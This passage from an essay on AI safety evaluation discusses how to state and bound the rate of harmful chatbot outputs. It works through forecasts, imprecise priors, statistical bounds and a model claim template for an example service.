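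In the third case, someone posts an attack online overnight. The next day, the service receives 5,000 hostile queries, and a fifth of them succeed. A sample of the previous day's prompts contains no trace of the attack. Zhao warns that the risk from attackers who adapt to a defense need not follow the distribution of ordinary use, and leaves such attackers to a separate security argument. The risk on the day of the attack still has a definite value, about 1,000 harmful answers in ten million, but the operator could not have calculated it the day before.

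### A month's queries are a finite set

The attack suggests a reply that denies the second premise, that use has no fixed distribution. Over a given month it does have one, because people send a particular list of queries and the service answers them. If the judge labels K of the N answers harmful, the realized rate is K/N. Someone can forecast that rate and score the forecast afterwards, as OpenAI did with its deployment simulation.

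A realized rate still depends on chance, even when the mix is known exactly. The mixed service answers 300 million queries in 30 days and has an expected count of 33 harmful outputs, but the actual count has about a 5% chance of falling outside the range from 22 to 45. Anyone making a claim about the service therefore has to state whether it concerns the actual count or the expected one.

The reply shows that the skeptic is wrong to call the month's risk undefined, but nobody can use it to set an upper bound on that risk in advance. Forecasts of rare harms are also hard to score, because the judge would have to examine all 300 million answers to find all 33 harmful outputs. A random sample of a million answers has only about a 10% chance of containing even one of them.

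### Probability as a forecaster's uncertainty

Another reply accepts that use keeps changing, but denies that the distribution in a guarantee has to be a fixed fact about use. It can instead describe what someone expects, as a Bayesian prior does. A forecaster who is unsure about next month's traffic on the mixed service can assign probabilities to several scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability | Average risk | Product |
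|---|---|---|---|
| The mix stays the same | 90% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sensitive prompts rise to 1% of traffic | 9% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Someone publishes a working attack | 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The products add up to an expected average risk of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The weighted scenarios form a single distribution over prompts, which satisfies the first premise.

This number is definite, but it depends on the forecaster. A third of it comes from the 1% chance of an attack. To justify that figure, the forecaster might count how often attacks followed past releases of all chatbots, of this developer's chatbots, or of chatbots with the same filter. The frequency may differ between these groups, which is the reference class problem again, as Hájek would expect. A long record of scored forecasts could show whose probabilities deserve trust, but a developer with a few major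 releases a year will build up such a record slowly.

Roth and Tolbert offer a partial solution when there are many predictions instead of one. Suppose two programs predict the risk of every prompt. Both match the observed rates in every group that has been checked, such as nurses or Spanish speakers, but they often disagree on individual prompts. The prompts to which the first program assigns a much higher risk than the second form a new group. The observed rate in that group cannot match both programs' predictions, so at least one program is wrong and its developers can correct it. Repeating this eventually removes any large disagreement over a large share of prompts. Roth and Tolbert concede that the problem remains for a single individual.

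For rare harms, the procedure needs a fine scale and a lot of data. If two programs' risk estimates for sensitive prompts are one in 10,000 and one in a million, the estimates differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. Ruling out the higher estimate takes about 30,000 answers to sensitive prompts, none of them harmful, which is three days of the mixed service's sensitive traffic.

### A set of possible mixes

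A more cautious forecaster may refuse to assign probabilities to the scenarios and give only a range of mixes. On this view, a set of distributions is enough for a guarantee. Even Majumdar allows a claim to specify a delimited class of distributions, and Zhao suggests using sets or intervals when nobody can defend exact frequencies. If sensitive prompts make up between 0.05% and 1% of the mixed service's traffic, its average risk is between 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, and the upper figure is a bound for every mix in that range.

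Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, use sets in a related way. Their method, HIP-LLM, has four steps:

1. The assessor sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python, and tests the model in each subdomain.
2. The method treats success rates within a domain as related, so results in one subdomain help to estimate the others. It treats separate domains as independent.
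3. The assessor describes earlier beliefs about the success rates by a set of priors instead of a single one. The method computes the result for many priors from the set and reports the lowest and highest values.
4. The method averages the success rates, weighting each by how often users bring that kind of task.

A coin shows how the set of priors works. Suppose it lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. The assessor allows any prior from a standard family, the beta distributions, whose two parameters both lie between 1 and 3. The estimated chance of heads then ranges from 0.29 to 0.43, depending on the prior. (The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38.)

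The sets in HIP-LLM thus express ignorance about the model's success rates before the test. The mix of tasks enters separately, through the weights in step 4, which can be fixed numbers or a probability distribution. To express ignorance of the mix as a range, an assessor has to repeat the calculation with different weights. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues did this for two reading tests. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions and 55.2% of the RACE-H questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. With the priors left out, the weighted averages are:

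| Share of RACE-H in use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

If we know only that RACE-H makes up between 10% and 90% of use, GPT-4o's success rate could be anywhere from 59% to 87%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 85% to 89%. Not knowing the mix therefore matters much more for GPT-4o than for Sonnet 4.5. We can still tell which model does better, because on these scores Sonnet 4.5 is ahead whenever RACE-H makes up more than about 3% of use.

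A set of priors does not make up for wrong weights. In a simulation where the true success rate was 58.6%, the researchers took the weights from the sizes of the data sets, as they had in most of their tests. HIP-LLM's central estimates ran from 57.1% to 57.5%, missing the true value partly because the weights were wrong. The researchers present such weights only as stand-ins for real data on use. The failure rates in their tests are also in the tens of percent, far higher than those of rare harms.

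The wider the set of mixes, the higher the upper end. Majumdar proves that for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average performance over all possible distributions equals the performance on the worst task. For risk, the corresponding statement is

max over all D of R(D) = max over all x of p(x)

For the mixed service's known prompts, this maximum is 10⁻⁴. A forecaster who knows nothing about the mix has to use the risk of the worst prompt.

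### Bounds that need no distribution

A uniform bound applies to every prompt, whether it comes from the nurse, the novelist or the attacker, so the first premise is false as stated. Majumdar concedes that worst-case claims are well defined, but argues that for a broad range of tasks they are either unattainable or empty.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) adapts a technique that control engineers use to keep machines within safe limits. It steers a language model's internal states away from those associated with unsafe text, but the paper states that this gives no worst-case guarantee. Such a guarantee would require a classifier that is right about every possible prompt and answer, but the safety data are finite, and a state that looks safe can still lead to unsafe text. Existing uniform bounds are mostly for services with a narrow purpose. For an open chatbot, the reply refutes the skeptic's argument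 but doesn't provide a useful numerical bound.

### Theorems, statistical bounds and forecasts

Some disagreement about guarantees arises because people use the word for three different things:

| Kind of guarantee | Support | Can it be wrong if its assumptions hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A proof or exact calculation | No |
| Statistical bound | A random sample | Yes, in up to 5% of cases at 95% confidence |
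| Forecast | Past data and judgment about the future | Yes, and only a track record shows how often |

BEAVER's bounds for single prompts are proven for a given model, judge and settings. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that their claims about a whole distribution of prompts are statistical, even though the bound for each prompt is deterministic. OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release.

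A statistical bound applies only to the data source that supplied its sample, even when the theorem behind it holds for any source. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a family of theorems that limit, with a chosen confidence, how often a trained classifier will be wrong on new data from the same source. Each of its certificates for a safety judge specifies a prompt distribution and a generator, meaning the model or models that wrote the answers. For one benchmark, the generator was a group of ten open models. Anyone who wants to use the judge on another model's answers has to label a new sample and compute the certificate again.

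A similar limit applies to time. A random sample of May's traffic supports a statistical bound for May, but applying that bound to June is a forecast unless the claim includes a limit on how far June's traffic may differ from May's.

### What a well-formed claim states

Kaur calculates what a clean test entitles a developer to say. Suppose a model's harm rate is either p or half of p. A clean test of n prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by

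[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Cutting those odds to a tenth takes 458 clean prompts if p is 1%, but 46,049 if p is 0.01%. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a clean run is strong evidence if p is 1%. If p is 0.01%, Kaur would let the developer claim only that the harm rate is below about 0.57%, at 95% confidence.

Kaur also proposes a reporting template that includes the category of harm, how the testers chose their prompts, what counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures, and the number of answers per prompt. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows why these details matter. It reports a response more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per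 answer, which is what users experience.

The template describes the test in detail but has no entry for how long the claim will hold. Zhao's model record sets a review date and lists changes that require a new assessment. It also names the customers, the service version and the judging procedure. In its invented example, a company will accept a billing chatbot only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. The estimate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance, although the true rate may well be below 2.5%.

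Between them, Kaur and Zhao cover seven things that a claim about a deployment has to state. For the mixed service, a complete claim could be:

| Element | Claim |
|---|---|
| Model and system version | The model, standing instructions, sampling settings, filters and tools in service since May 1 |
| Judge | A named version of a classifier, with a person checking every flag |
| Quantity | Average risk per answer, at most 11 in a million |
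| Population | All queries to the public chat service, each counted once |
| Period | June 1 to June 30 |
| Permitted change | No prompt becomes more than ten times as common as in May, new kinds of prompt make up at most one query in a million, and the system stays the same |
| Confidence | 95%, for the random sampling only |

To support it, the operator draws three million queries at random from May's traffic and finds no harmful answers. The mixed service has about a 72% chance of passing this test. The average risk in May is then below one in a million, at 95% confidence. Allowing every prompt to become ten times as common raises the bound to ten in a million, and the new kinds of prompt raise it to eleven in a million.

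This claim combines all three kinds of guarantee. The limit for May is a statistical bound, and a theorem converts it into a limit for June, provided that June differs from May by no more than the permitted change. The assumption that it will is a forecast, which the 95% confidence level doesn't cover. The claim is also loose, since it allows an expected 3,300 harmful outputs in the month, 100 times the mixed service's true figure of 33. The size of the test accounts for a factor of nine, and the allowance for change accounts for nearly all the rest.

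The nurse's average risk of 50 in a million is above the bound but doesn't contradict it, because the bound applies to the population of all queries. A hospital would need a separate claim with its own nurses as the population. The claim no longer applies once the model is connected to patient records, because the system has changed. It also stops applying after the attack, because the attack's 5,000 queries make up 17 in a million of the month's traffic and the claim allows only one in a million for new kinds of prompt. To keep the claim valid through such an attack, an operator would have had to allow for 17 in a million from the start, which would have raised the bound to 27 in a million.
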